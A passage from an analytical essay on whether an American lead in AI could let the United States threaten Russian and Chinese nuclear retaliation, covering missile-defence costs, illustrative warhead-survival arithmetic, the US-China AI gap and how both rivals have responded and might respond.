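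Other costs have little to do with AI. SpaceX charges about $4,200 per kilogram for a dedicated Falcon 9 launch. At that price, launching Pimpale's 100,000 satellites would cost $420 billion instead of $10 billion. His lower price depends on SpaceX's much larger Starship rocket becoming fully reusable. Better software also wouldn't stop the thin air at 300–500 km from dragging the satellites down.

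Pimpale thinks AI could cut the price of a ground-based interceptor from $70 million to $3 million. But each interceptor also needs a silo that costs about $21 million, mostly for labour and materials that AI wouldn't make much cheaper. The combined cost would fall from $91 million to $24 million, less than a fourfold saving. He suggests keeping several interceptors in one battery and putting many small kill vehicles on each rocket. This would spread the cost of the silo and seems more realistic than the constellation, but it wouldn't help tell warheads from decoys.

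### The cost of one more missile

In a long arms race, the United States would need to spend less on stopping each extra missile than the rival spent on adding it (a cost-exchange ratio below one). Each extra missile in a salvo from one place requires about 780 more satellites to stop it. If the missile costs $70 million, the price of an American ground-based interceptor, each satellite would have to cost less than about $90,000.

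| Price of each satellite | Cost of stopping one more missile | Ratio | Ratio if the rival must buy ten missiles for one to survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| $22 million | $17 billion | 245 | 25 |
| $2.2 million, after a tenfold saving | $1.7 billion | 25 | 2.5 |
| $200,000, Pimpale's price with launch | $156 million | 2.2 | 0.2 |

The last column supports Pimpale's argument, because if a first strike destroys nine missiles out of ten, the rival has to buy ten to add one to its retaliation. But this calculation doesn't apply to a submarine that escapes with its whole load, and it leaves out what the United States would spend on the strike. The ratio also matters less if the United States can finish the system before the rival has time to build more missiles.

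A rival could respond by replacing its missiles with faster-burning ones, without building more. Richard Garwin, a physicist who criticised an earlier American plan for orbital interceptors in 1990, thought a missile that finished burning in 100 seconds would be only 5% heavier. In the formula above, cutting the burn time from 190 seconds to 100 reduces an interceptor's reach from 640 km to 280 km and requires about five times as many satellites. The rival would need years to replace its missiles, but the United States would also need years to launch the satellites, and everyone could see the launches.

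Shooting down the satellites might be cheaper still. A 1990 study at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory estimated that small anti-satellite weapons had a cost advantage of about 40 to one over undefended interceptors in orbit, though the anti-satellite weapons would probably cost more than it assumed. Pimpale argues, however, that after a first strike the rival would have few such weapons left and would struggle to coordinate them.

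### Counting the survivors

Suppose an imaginary rival has 600 warheads ready to fire, and an American strike works very well.

| Where the warheads are | Number | Share destroyed | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silos | 300 | 95% | 15 |
| Mobile launchers | 200 | 90% | 20 |
| Submarines at sea | 100 | 80% | 20 |
| Total | 600 | 91% | 55 |

If missile defences stop 80% of the surviving warheads, 11 get through. All of these percentages are invented, and the ones for launchers and submarines are far more favourable to the attacker than today's evidence supports.

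The result depends heavily on whether the rival launches its silo missiles on warning. If it does, 340 warheads fly instead of 55, and 68 get through if the defence still stops the same share. But a defence with a fixed number of interceptors would stop a smaller share of a larger attack. At today's success rate, a defence with 220 interceptors could fire four at each of 55 warheads and stop about 53. Against 340 warheads, it could fire one at each of 220 and stop about 121, leaving about 219 to reach their targets.

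Averages can also mislead because a submarine escapes with all its missiles or none. An average of 20 surviving warheads at sea usually means that the actual number would be either fewer than 20 or many more. If the United States had an independent 95% chance of tracking each of six submarines, it would track all six 74% of the time. In the other 26% of cases, it would face at least one submarine's full load. A Russian submarine could carry about 100 warheads, according to War on the Rocks' *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*.

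### When failures come together

Interceptor failures often have a common cause, although most of these calculations treat them as independent. One faulty part could disable every interceptor of the same design, and a decoy that fools the first kill vehicle will probably fool the next three. The American Physical Society warns that firing more interceptors doesn't help in such cases.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a shared flaw makes every interceptor miss. To keep the average at 55%, each interceptor must have about a 69% chance of a hit when the flaw is absent. Four shots then destroy a warhead 79% of the time, compared with 96% if interceptors miss independently, and even a hundred shots couldn't raise that 79% above 80%. It is hard to tell from the test record whether misses are independent or share a cause, because the United States has fired a salvo in only one test, which used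 two interceptors.

Shared causes can sometimes help the attacker. If one tracking method either finds all six submarines or loses them all, and works 95% of the time, the chance of complete success is 95%, compared with 74% if each submarine were tracked independently. The other 5% of the time, all six submarines survive. Similarly, a defence that stops 80% of 55 warheads on average might stop all of them four times out of five and none the rest of the time. The average number getting through would still be 11, but the actual number would be either zero or 55.

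A president might find that gamble more tempting than relying on a defence with independent failures, which would have only about a one-in-200,000 chance of stopping all 55. The gamble would also be harder to judge in advance, because the outcome would depend on whether an undiscovered flaw existed.

The best protection against shared failures is a second layer of defence that works differently. The Heritage Foundation's *Missile Defense for the 21st Century*, which supports Golden Dome, stresses that several layers give more than one chance to shoot a missile down. Balloons that confuse a midcourse interceptor are still packed inside the missile during the boost phase, so they wouldn't also confuse a boost-phase interceptor. If each layer independently stopped 80%, only about two of the 55 warheads would get through. But both layers need early-warning satellites and communications, and a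 failure in those systems could disable both.

### Ways around the shield

A rival could avoid sending its warheads on the high, predictable paths that most missile defences are designed to stop. The American Physical Society lists several alternatives. A ship near the American coast could fire short-range missiles. A warhead could go into orbit and come down from an unexpected direction. Glide vehicles launched on rockets can turn in the upper atmosphere, and cruise missiles fly low the whole way. Russia is also developing a nuclear-armed underwater drone, Poseidon, and a nuclear-powered cruise missile, Burevestnik.

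Orbital interceptors could help against some of these, because glide vehicles and orbital weapons are both launched on large rockets. The interceptors couldn't stop a cruise missile or an underwater drone. If five of the 55 surviving warheads were delivered by those means, even a perfect defence against ballistic missiles would leave five cities at risk.

Pimpale expects few of these weapons to matter after a first strike. Most cruise missiles need an aircraft or submarine that can get close to the United States, and he thinks existing air defences could shoot down the slower ones. Glide vehicles are heavy, so he guesses that a surviving submarine might carry three to five. He would protect coastal cities from underwater drones with sonar and torpedoes. Each of these arguments is reasonable alone, but the United States would have to build all of these defences around its cities, because a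 rival would need only one route that worked.

### What 11 warheads would mean

All the cases above are failures for someone who thinks losing one city is intolerable. To have a 90% chance of stopping all 55 survivors, a defence would need a 99.8% chance of stopping each one, if its failures were independent. By the rule of thumb for rehearsals, showing that level of reliability with 95% confidence would take nearly 1,600 successful tests in a row. The United States carried out 20 tests in 25 years, and recent ones cost $200–300 million each.

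Someone who counts each city saved would value the same defence highly. If every warhead were aimed at a different city, stopping 44 of 55 would save 44 cities and perhaps tens of millions of people. This is the reasoning behind damage limitation, and it makes most sense once nuclear war is unavoidable. A president who was certain that all 600 warheads were about to be launched could expect 120 to get through an 80% defence if he waited, and 11 if he struck first and destroyed most of the missiles in their silos.

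A president who wasn't certain an attack was coming would have to weigh the loss of those 11 cities against the chance of losing none. If he thought an attack was 5% likely, he would lose six cities on average by waiting and 11 by striking. Striking would lose fewer cities on average only if the likelihood of an attack were above about 9%, and that assumes the strike worked as planned. If the rival launched on warning and 68 warheads got through, the threshold would rise to 57%. These thresholds count only American cities and leave out the people American warheads would kill.

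## Whether an AI advantage could arrive faster than rivals adapt

Russia and China could weaken most of the threats described so far if they had enough time. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the critical question is whether AI progress turns into a military advantage faster than threatened states adapt to it. If it does, those states would be vulnerable until they adapted. This could happen because AI improves extremely fast, or because bureaucracy or politics slows a threatened government's response.

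Suppose the United States needs *F* years to field a new system. Russia notices *N* years after the work begins, and then needs *R* years to put a countermeasure in place. The window lasts

*N* + *R* − *F*

years, and if the result is zero or less there is no window. An AI lead shortens *F*, and secrecy lengthens *N*. *R* might be a few weeks for netting over a road, but Pimpale expects a new submarine to take at least five to seven years.

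### How big the American lead is

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines models' scores on many standard tests into one index. From 2023 to the end of 2025, every model at the top of that index was American. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the American standards agency NIST, found a similar gap. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, on cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. According to *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), the model performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of only two months. CAISI's figure is more convincing because CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and kept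 some private, so developers could not have trained their models on those.

The United States' AI lead over China may be shrinking. In a study by AISI, China's leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, matched the best closed models of four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Epoch AI estimates that open models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, but that figure does not compare Chinese models with American ones.

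Researchers at Stanford University concluded that the gap between the two countries had "effectively closed". Business Today (2026) reports that Anthropic's best model led by only 2.7% in March 2026. Rogelberg (2026) notes that Stanford's finding rests on Arena scores, which come from people choosing between two models' answers. Two models can look equal on everyday requests and still differ greatly on hard research.

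How far Chinese models appear to trail American ones depends on the test. In July 2026, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 became the first Chinese model to top Arena's coding ranking. That month AISI and CAISI also tested it on 41 flaws in the Chrome browser, using a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2% and the leading American models 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American models gained full control of the target in 20 of the 41 cases, and Kimi K3 in none.

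A lead of a few months can also represent a larger gap in capability than it used to. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi guesses that Kimi K3 is about six months behind the best closed models, a smaller gap than before, but adds that "the months are denser now". AISI estimates that the length of cyber task a model can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model with a seven-month lead can complete tasks 2.8 times as long as its rival can. If the doubling time fell to two months, a four-month lead would mean completing tasks four times as long.

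None of these tests measures whether a model can find a missile truck in a radar image or a submarine in a sonar recording. They also cover only models that companies have released, and either country could have a better one in secret.

A lead in AI models also gives a military advantage only once the armed forces can use them. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) write in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* that the United States has little ability to use its most powerful models for many important defence needs, because it lacks suitable computers and its procurement is too slow. They say that Chinese AI companies already work closely with the armed forces. The paper comes from Los Alamos, a nuclear weapons laboratory, and asks for a large AI computing centre for defence science, so they have a reason to stress the shortage. But if they are right, the American lead in military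 AI could be much shorter than seven months.

### Months of lead and years of building

Major weapons take far longer than seven months to build. Construction of the first Columbia-class missile submarine began in 2020 and should end in 2031. Generous and colleagues say that even modest changes to an American warhead typically take a decade. Golden Dome's second phase is due ten years after Trump ordered the system.

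Satellites can be much quicker to deploy. SpaceX took about five years to build its large Starlink constellation, but it controlled the design, the factory and the rockets. Radar satellites and interceptors are more complicated, and the government would have to connect them to weapons and commanders.

Today's seven-month lead would probably be too short for the two-to-five-year build-up, or "breakout", that Pimpale describes. If China stayed seven months behind, then seven months into the American build-up it would have AI as good as the AI that had started it. China could use that AI to design countermeasures during the remaining 17 to 53 months. Pimpale's argument holds only if the lead is longer or grows during the build-up.

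The lead has stayed short partly because companies copy one another. OpenAI's o1 model introduced step-by-step reasoning before answering, and Pimpale points out that this soon appeared in models from other companies, including DeepSeek. Chinese companies have also tried distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. If American companies kept their best models private, rivals could not train on those models' answers. The lead might then grow, but public tests would no longer show it.

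### AI that speeds up research

The lead could grow much faster if AI took over AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI system working around the clock, each doing world-class research at 100 times human speed. They point out that even if this sped up overall progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year.

Suppose AI progress sped up in the United States seven months before it did in China. By the time China sped up too, American AI would be ahead by nearly six years of progress at today's pace. But China would still be only seven months behind in calendar time, so the United States would have to build and use any decisive weapon within months, or use its advantage to stop China from catching up.

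No acceleration in AI progress measured in 2026 comes close to tenfold. Anthropic has reported no sustained twofold acceleration in its own AI progress. That is one company's self-assessment, and it doesn't rule out a later jump.

However, AI's ability to do long tasks has grown faster than Pimpale's scenario assumes. He expected models to complete tasks lasting several days on their own in the early 2030s. In 2026 the strongest models completed The Last Ones, AISI's 20-hour simulated attack, in six or seven of ten attempts. But hacking a test network has a clear goal and gives quick feedback, while a researcher also has to decide which questions are worth asking.

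Generous and colleagues think AI will also speed up weapons research. They say defence planning relies on separate timelines for weapons programmes and for science, and they expect AI to make science advance much faster than weapons programmes. For example, between 1994 and 2016, the accuracy of computer predictions for the most complex proteins rose from about 14% to 32%. At that rate, biologists would have had to wait until the 2070s for the accuracy that the AI system AlphaFold reached within a few years.

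They also compare costs. Six mathematicians might take a year and about $1 million to produce one promising idea for breaking a code. AI agents could generate and test a thousand algorithms in a few minutes for a few hundred dollars. The agents would therefore be worth using even if each algorithm had only a tiny chance of working.

This works only when an answer is easy to check. Generous and colleagues include new ways of identifying undersea vehicles among their examples, but I doubt those would be easy to check.

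A computer can check a proposed solution to a code almost instantly, but a navy would have to test a new sensor at sea, against a submarine that was trying to hide. Software that reanalyses old sonar recordings is easier to check, provided the navy knows where the submarines were when the recordings were made.

### What AI can't hurry

Amdahl's law gives the overall gain when AI speeds up only part of a project. If AI can do a share *p* of the work *s* times faster, the whole project becomes

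1 / (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*)

times faster. Take a ten-year weapons programme with five years of design and analysis and five years of building and testing. If AI did the design and analysis ten times faster, the programme would still take five and a half years, so it would be only 1.8 times faster. To finish in two years, the low end of Pimpale's estimate, the country would also have to cut the building and testing from five years to a year and a half.

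The United States could save some time by building several prototypes at once or opening more factories. Simulation could replace some tests, and AI can make simulations much faster. Generous and colleagues cite a weather model whose developers reported that it ran 45,000 times faster than traditional methods. But engineers can trust a simulation only if they have real measurements to check it against, and they have few measurements of a rival's submarines or decoys.

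Armed forces would then have to learn to use the new weapons. Winter-Levy expects testing, new doctrine (the official principles for how forces fight) and bureaucratic changes to take much longer than a technological breakthrough, especially when a mistake could start a nuclear war. He thinks nobody can know how long this would take, and that the time would vary between states and leaders. Lalwani still wants governments to prepare for very fast AI progress, even if they consider it unlikely.

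Bureaucracy slows the defender too. But sending trucks out of their garrisons requires much less preparation than a disarming strike.

### Advantages that rivals can't see

The table applies the formula for the length of a window to new equipment, which rivals can see, and to better analysis of existing data, which Winter-Levy thinks they may not notice. All the numbers are invented.

| | New satellites and interceptors | Better analysis of existing data |
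|---|---|---|
| Time to field the system (*F*) | 4 years | 6 months |
| Time until the rival notices (*N*) | 1 year | 3 years |
| Time to put a countermeasure in place (*R*) | 2 years | 1 year |
| Window of vulnerability | None; the countermeasure is ready a year early | 3.5 years |

Better analysis is the most likely way for an AI advantage to arrive before rivals adapt. It needs no new factories or launches, so the slow steps that limit overall speed under Amdahl's law matter much less. A lead in AI models also helps most directly with analysis. The Soviet navy may not have known how often American submarines followed its own, and a rival might know even less about a program running in an American data centre.

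Any advantage gained before rivals adapted would probably be narrow. Software can't find a submarine that no sensor has recorded, so better software would mainly expose missile trucks. A rival might also end the advantage by changing the trucks' routes or radios for unrelated reasons.

The United States would find this kind of advantage especially hard to trust. An interceptor either hits a test target or misses it, but a list of the launchers that software has found doesn't include the ones it missed. Analysts could estimate the number missing by comparing two methods. Suppose each method finds 100 launchers, and 90 of them appear on both lists. If the methods miss launchers independently, the total is about

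100 × 100 / 90 ≈ 111.

The two lists together contain 110 launchers, so about one is missing. But if ten more launchers were in a tunnel where neither method could detect them, both lists would be the same and the estimate would still be one.

Rivals can also feed the software misleading data. Winter-Levy suggests they could alter missile tests they expect the United States to observe, so that American models learn the wrong patterns.

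Rapid progress makes it harder to establish a record of reliability. If an intelligence agency replaced its model every six months, three years of correct predictions would come from six models, and the newest would have hardly any record. The agency could test the newest model on old data, but that data would include only tricks the rival had already used. Waiting would give a president better grounds for confidence, but also give the rival more time to learn about the method and move its missiles.

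## How Russia and China have responded and what they would do next

Russia and China would probably see an American lead in AI coming long before the United States could use it to disarm them. American missile defence has posed a similarly distant threat for more than 20 years, so Russia's response to it is probably the best guide to what Russia would do about AI. China's behaviour is harder to interpret, because its government barely acknowledges that it is building more nuclear weapons.

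### Russia's response to missile defence

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed the United States and the Soviet Union only very limited defences against long-range missiles, so that neither could block the other's retaliation. The United States withdrew in June 2002. President Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake but said it didn't threaten Russia's security. The day after the withdrawal took effect, Russia renounced START II, a treaty that would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads. Russia could therefore keep its SS-18 heavy missiles, which can each carry ten warheads.

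This first response cost little because Russia already owned the missiles. Later, in 2018, Putin unveiled six "next-generation" strategic weapons and presented them as an answer to American missile defence, according to Grey Dynamics' *Signal and Substance*.

Kristensen and colleagues say Russia's leaders have long believed that American missile defence is a real future risk to their ability to retaliate. It has never been much of a present risk, because the United States still has so few interceptors, but Russia has spent two decades preparing for a stronger defence that might exist one day. Russia probably wouldn't wait for proof that American AI could find its missiles before preparing for that too.

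Burevestnik, one of the weapons Putin unveiled, is a nuclear-powered cruise missile. Its reactor should let it fly far enough to approach the United States from almost any direction. Nearly a dozen tests have failed. In one, Russia lost the missile at sea, and an accident during the recovery attempt killed five scientists and two soldiers. Putin claimed a successful test in 2023 but gave no details. *Nuclear Arsenal of Russia* describes a second claim, of a 14,000 km flight in October 2025, which nobody outside Russia has verified. According to the paper, Russia is unlikely to deploy the missile before 2027.

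Poseidon is a nuclear-powered underwater drone that would carry a warhead to an enemy's coast, out of reach of missile interceptors. In October 2025, Putin said that a submarine had launched one and that it had run on its reactor for the first time. Sarmat is an intercontinental ballistic missile meant to replace the SS-18, and it can reportedly fly over the South Pole. Russia had planned to introduce it in 2018 but was still testing it in September 2024, when a failed test badly damaged the test silo. Sarmat's flight on May 12, 2026, was its first known success since April 2022.

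Russia designed these weapons to get past American interceptors after launch. They might succeed, but they wouldn't necessarily survive an American first strike, and AI would help the United States most before launch. A researcher has identified a probable Burevestnik base about 360 km north of Moscow, with nine launch pads next to a nuclear storage site. The United States could target it without advanced AI. Sarmat missiles will sit in known silos, and Poseidon would survive only if the submarine carrying it did.

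Russia has also worked on missiles that would be harder to find. General Sergei Karakaev, who commands its land-based missile force, said in 2022 that a new missile would be more mobile than the current Yars, and in 2023 he emphasised its stealth. He mentioned no such project in his annual interviews in 2024 and 2025. The war in Ukraine may have taken up the factories' capacity. Since 2023, Karakaev's force has claimed to be about 90% modern, and at one missile field it was loading only about two new missiles a year.

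### Russia's nuclear policy and the drone attack

In 2024, Russia broadened its published conditions for using nuclear weapons. Under the 2020 policy, a conventional attack could justify nuclear use only if it threatened the existence of the state. The new policy requires only a critical threat to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus. It also allows nuclear use if Russia has reliable data on a massive launch of aircraft, cruise missiles or drones that cross its border.

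Ukraine's drone attack on five air bases in June 2025 came close to meeting these conditions. It destroyed bombers that could have taken part in nuclear retaliation, and the policy covers attacks on military infrastructure that would disrupt a nuclear response. But the drones took off from trucks inside Russia, so they didn't cross the border in a massive wave. Russia answered with conventional missiles and drones.

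This is good evidence that Russia's leaders don't treat the policy as an automatic trigger, but weaker evidence about how they would respond to an American attack on their missile trucks. Bomber bases hold only about 200 of Russia's 1,796 deployed warheads, and Ukraine had no nuclear weapons to destroy the rest with. If American weapons began hitting the missile trucks, Russian leaders would have much more reason to think that a disarming strike had begun.

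Russia has been fairly restrained since the New START treaty expired in February 2026. Five months earlier, Putin had offered to keep to the treaty's main limits for another year, although the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes that the offer included no verification. President Trump told a reporter it sounded like a good idea, but his government later rejected it. Russian officials then said they would observe the limits as long as the United States did, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons*. Putin plans to reconsider in 2027.

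The offer was also convenient for Russia. Its factories are slow and the United States could add many warheads, so Russia might lose an arms race. But it has about 810 strategic warheads in storage and could load some fairly quickly if it became more worried. American commanders have overestimated how fast Russia would build. Five years ago they predicted a significant increase in its shorter-range nuclear weapons, which hasn't happened.

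### What weakness in AI means for Russia

Putin told Russian students in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world, and added that nobody should have a monopoly. Russia has since fallen well behind the United States and China. In Pimpale's scenario, Russia uses freely available models that are several years old. Russia may have better models than that, because China's best open models trail the leading closed ones by months and Russia can download them. It may have more trouble getting enough advanced chips and engineers to adapt those models for its armed forces.

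A country that is weak in AI can't easily tell what a stronger rival's software can detect. If American analysts learned to spot Russian missile trucks under netting with AI, Russia might not have software good enough to check whether its netting still worked. It would have to guess, and frightened planners tend to overestimate the threat. Russia would also prefer responses that require little software, such as adding warheads, jamming satellites, or firing earlier.

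In *Waltzing into uncertainty*, Zatsepina (2026) argues that Russian ideas about deterrence would make the resulting confusion worse. The Russian defence ministry's encyclopaedia defines "strategic deterrence" as a coordinated set of forceful and non-forceful measures to keep a rival from doing strategic damage, which covers more than threats of retaliation. Russia can use these measures continuously, in peace and war. Zatsepina links this approach to a tradition of coercive signals, deliberate ambiguity and early escalation.

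An American AI system built on the assumption that Russia thinks about deterrence the way Americans do might therefore mistake a Russian warning for preparation for an attack, even if the system worked as designed. Zatsepina bases her argument on doctrine and speeches and makes no claim about how Russia uses AI in nuclear decisions. She shows how such a mistake could happen but does not establish how likely it is.

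In the early 1980s, the Soviet Union used a computer program called VRYAN to estimate the risk of an American first strike. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, the Soviets fed it selective information that tended to confirm their suspicions. Its biased results contributed to a scare in 1983, when Soviet nuclear forces went to higher readiness during a NATO exercise. A modern Russian AI model could process far more intelligence than VRYAN, but its estimates could be biased in the same way if officials gave it only the reports they expected their leaders to believe.

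### China's expansion

The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, up from about 620 now, and in 2022 it projected about 1,500 by 2035. The larger figure is still often cited, and *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) says China is on a trajectory to reach it. But the Pentagon has left that figure out of its last three annual reports, and the latest says that production has slowed.

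To reach 1,500 warheads by 2035, China would have to add nearly 100 a year. Kristensen and colleagues think this is possible but say the Pentagon seems to have made its projection by simply extending the growth of 2019–2023. China's existing plutonium and enriched uranium might be enough for about 1,000 warheads, so it would need new material for the rest. Two reactors under construction could supply it, though China says they are for civilian use. Earlier American forecasts were much too high. In 1984, American intelligence projected more than 800 Chinese warheads by 1994, but the Pentagon still counted only a little over 200 in 2020.

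Even 1,500 Chinese warheads would be only about 40% of the current American stockpile. Breaking Defense (2025) puts the figure at less than a third because it also counts retired American warheads. China doesn't seem to be close to matching the United States, though it wouldn't need to match it to retaliate.

The most visible part of the expansion is the three silo fields that China has been building in its northern deserts since 2020. Yumen has 120 silos, Hami 110 and Yulin 90, spaced about 3 km apart. They lie deeper inland than nearly all of China's other long-range missile bases, out of reach of American conventional cruise missiles. China is also building 30 silos elsewhere for older liquid-fuelled missiles.

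China's 320 desert silos would increase the number of warheads needed for a disarming strike, whether or not the United States had better AI. Firing two warheads at each silo would use 640 of the 1,770 that the United States has deployed. If it also had to fire a dozen at each of China's 132 mobile launchers, it would need 2,224 in total. Perfect tracking might reduce the dozen to two and the total to 904. An AI lead could therefore bring the total back within the number deployed, but it would not reduce the 640 needed for the silos.

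China's silos also have weaknesses. The Pentagon says that more than 100 contain missiles, but Kristensen and colleagues saw no widespread loading in images from several satellite companies. American intelligence reported in 2024 that corruption had left some silos with lids that didn't open properly. That spring, structures appeared over more than 30 silos at Yumen, probably to protect them during repairs. An attacker could hardly count on the faults lasting, but China's leaders may trust their own missiles less than foreign planners do.

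### Readiness, submarines and the Pacific test

To protect its silo missiles, China is preparing to be able to launch them on warning of an attack, which it calls an "early warning counterstrike". By early 2025 it probably had five early-warning satellites, and its missile force has practised the procedure. In one exercise in 2021, officers told a missile battalion that an enemy strike would "kill" it in five minutes. Instead of evacuating, the commander ordered a launch on the spot.

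The Pentagon takes this as evidence that China intends to launch on warning. Kristensen and colleagues are more cautious, arguing that China could use the satellites and drills to move and prepare its missiles in a crisis without deciding to fire before an attack landed. They also see little evidence that China has abandoned its promise never to use nuclear weapons first, though China might not see firing on warning as breaking that promise.

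President Xi Jinping's distrust of his officers may slow the change. He has removed the missile force's top commanders in a series of corruption investigations, and Kristensen and colleagues doubt that he would give the force custody of warheads in normal times. China told other governments in April 2026 that its forces stay at a "moderate" level of alert and raise it only on an order from the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs.

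China is also improving its submarines. Their newer missile, the JL-3, has a range of about 10,000 km, enough to reach the northwestern United States from the seas off northern China but not from the South China Sea, where the submarines are mainly based. Since May 2025, one submarine has periodically docked at an old northern base. The reason isn't clear, but moving north would put more American cities within range. A quieter class, the Type 096, is behind schedule. American naval researchers told the *Financial Times* in 2024 that Russia was helping with its propulsion.

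On July 6, 2026, a Chinese submarine fired a missile more than 7,200 km into the Pacific. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, counts this as China's third missile test in the Pacific, after one in the 1980s and one in 2024. The missile seems to have been a JL-2, which the Pentagon believes China has replaced with the JL-3. The JL-2 can't reach the American mainland from Chinese waters. The test is therefore better evidence of whether a crew can carry out a launch than of how much damage China's current submarines could do.

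China's official statements suggest that nothing important has changed. In a government white paper from late 2025, China promises to keep its nuclear forces at the minimum its security requires. The Wire China's *Why China’s Nuclear Ambitions Are Worrying the World* quotes the government as saying it "never has and never will engage in any nuclear arms race". China has never said how many weapons that minimum is, so the promise is compatible with almost any number.

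China has been much more direct about American plans. In May 2025 its foreign ministry urged the United States to give up the Golden Dome missile shield, and China and Russia called the programme deeply destabilising in a joint statement that month. The shield barely existed at the time, so their objection fits Russia's earlier habit of treating missile defence as a future threat.

### Why China is expanding

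Researchers disagree about whether China is expanding its nuclear arsenal mainly to protect its ability to retaliate or to gain wider political influence. If it fears a first strike, an American AI lead that made its weapons easier to track should lead it to build more, but it might build just as much without any such threat if it mainly wants influence.

China would have reason to fear an American first strike. Wu Riqiang's model of hypothetical attacks suggests that China could easily have lost nearly all its retaliatory force in 2000 or 2010. China has since put its new silos beyond the reach of cruise missiles, acquired early-warning satellites, and trained crews to survive an attack. It would have less reason to do these things if it only wanted to impress foreigners. Taylor Fravel and two colleagues write in the subtitle of a 2023 article that American strategy is fuelling China's growing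 arsenal.

But Wu's results raise the question of why China, after putting up with a weak deterrent for decades, started digging hundreds of silos in 2020. American weapons had improved, but they had been improving for a long time. Tong Zhao, a Chinese nuclear expert at the Carnegie Endowment, gives more weight to a political change. In his account, Chinese leaders came to believe that a larger arsenal would make the United States respect China and stop trying to hold back its rise, even though they had no detailed military plan for using it.

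Chinese doctrine gives this explanation some support. It describes nuclear weapons as part of a "strategic counterbalance", which Kristensen and colleagues read as a possible attempt to offset American military advantages and shape the global balance of power. China also displays new missiles at parades. The Pentagon says China is probably seeking weapons with yields below ten kilotons, which would be more useful for threats in a regional war than for destroying American cities in retaliation.

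Kristensen and colleagues think that China probably had several reasons, including fear of a first strike, missile defence and national prestige. These reasons can reinforce each other. Leaders who think the United States is determined to stop China's rise will find an American first strike easier to imagine. They would probably see an American AI lead as further evidence of that aim, particularly if it came with restrictions on the chips China can buy.

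China's government has long treated AI as a military matter. Its 2019 defence white paper said that "intelligent warfare", meaning war that relies heavily on AI, was on the horizon. Chinese researchers have also written about using AI to find American submarines, so they probably already accept that American AI could be used to look for Chinese ones. But China is much closer to the United States in AI than Russia is, so it can test its camouflage against good models of its own and can hope to catch up.

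### Responses that AI didn't cause

Most of what Russia and China have done so far has causes other than an American AI lead. For each change, the table lists the likely cause and how useful the change would be against such a lead.

| Change | When it became visible | Likely cause | Usefulness against an AI lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burevestnik, Poseidon and Sarmat | 2018 | American missile defence | Little, unless they survive until launch |
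| Peresvet lasers with Russian mobile missiles | About 2019 | Spy satellites | Could deny images to American software |
| Chinese silo fields | 2020–21 | Disputed | Use up American warheads |
| Chinese glide vehicle that flew around the world | 2021 | Probably missile defence | Little before launch |
| Chinese early-warning satellites and drills | By the early 2020s | Fear of losing missiles in a first strike | Allow launch before the missiles are lost |
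| Scattering of Russia's Tu-160 bombers | 2025 | Ukrainian drones | Makes surprise attack harder |

China started building its missile silo fields more than two years before the public release of ChatGPT, and Russia began responding to missile defence two decades before that release. An American AI lead therefore can't explain either decision, although it could now give both governments a reason to continue.

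The clearest response to AI itself came in November 2024, when President Biden and President Xi both said that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) claims that the armed forces of the United States, China and Russia are racing to put AI tools into their nuclear command systems, but SIPRI describes the extent of this as an area of growing uncertainty. In any case, a government might adopt AI because it is useful, not because it fears the American lead.

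A response to AI in particular would be easier to identify if it followed a specific American advance. If Russia changed its truck routes and radio habits within weeks of learning about new American tracking software, the software would be the obvious cause. But Russia would have strong reason to keep such a change secret, so some of the earliest responses may be the hardest for outsiders to see.

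### Ranking the next responses

The table lists the main responses to a growing American AI lead, roughly from most to least likely. The ratings are judgements. "Danger" means the risk of an accidental or unnecessarily early nuclear war.

| Response | Cost | Speed | Danger | More likely from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide and disperse more | Low | Days to months | Low, but higher in a crisis | Both |
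| Put more warheads on existing missiles | Low | Months to years | Moderate | Russia |
| Rely more on launch on warning | Low once the sensors exist | Immediate for Russia; years for China | High | Both |
| Build more missiles, silos and submarines | High | Five years or more | Moderate | China |
| Jam or attack satellites | Low for jamming, more for weapons | Minutes to years | High in a crisis | Both |
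| Sabotage American AI projects | Low for hacking | Weeks to months | Low if nobody notices; very high for missile strikes | China |
| Let more officers order a launch | Very low | Days | High | Russia |
| Automate launch | Moderate | Years | Very high | Russia |

Putting more warheads on existing missiles would help Russia more on submarines than in silos. A silo missile with more warheads would be a more valuable target but no harder to destroy. Russia could put 50% more warheads on each Borei submarine, so that any that survived an American attack could do more damage, though American analysts might see the loading in port.

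China is better placed than Russia to build new weapons. CNN reported in 2025 that sites connected with China's missile force and missile production had grown by about 2 million square metres since early 2020. China could also keep more warheads on the missiles it already has, which would improve its readiness without new silos. This would probably be its quickest useful response if it learned that American software could track its missile-carrying trucks, but it would require Xi to trust his officers more than he seems to now.

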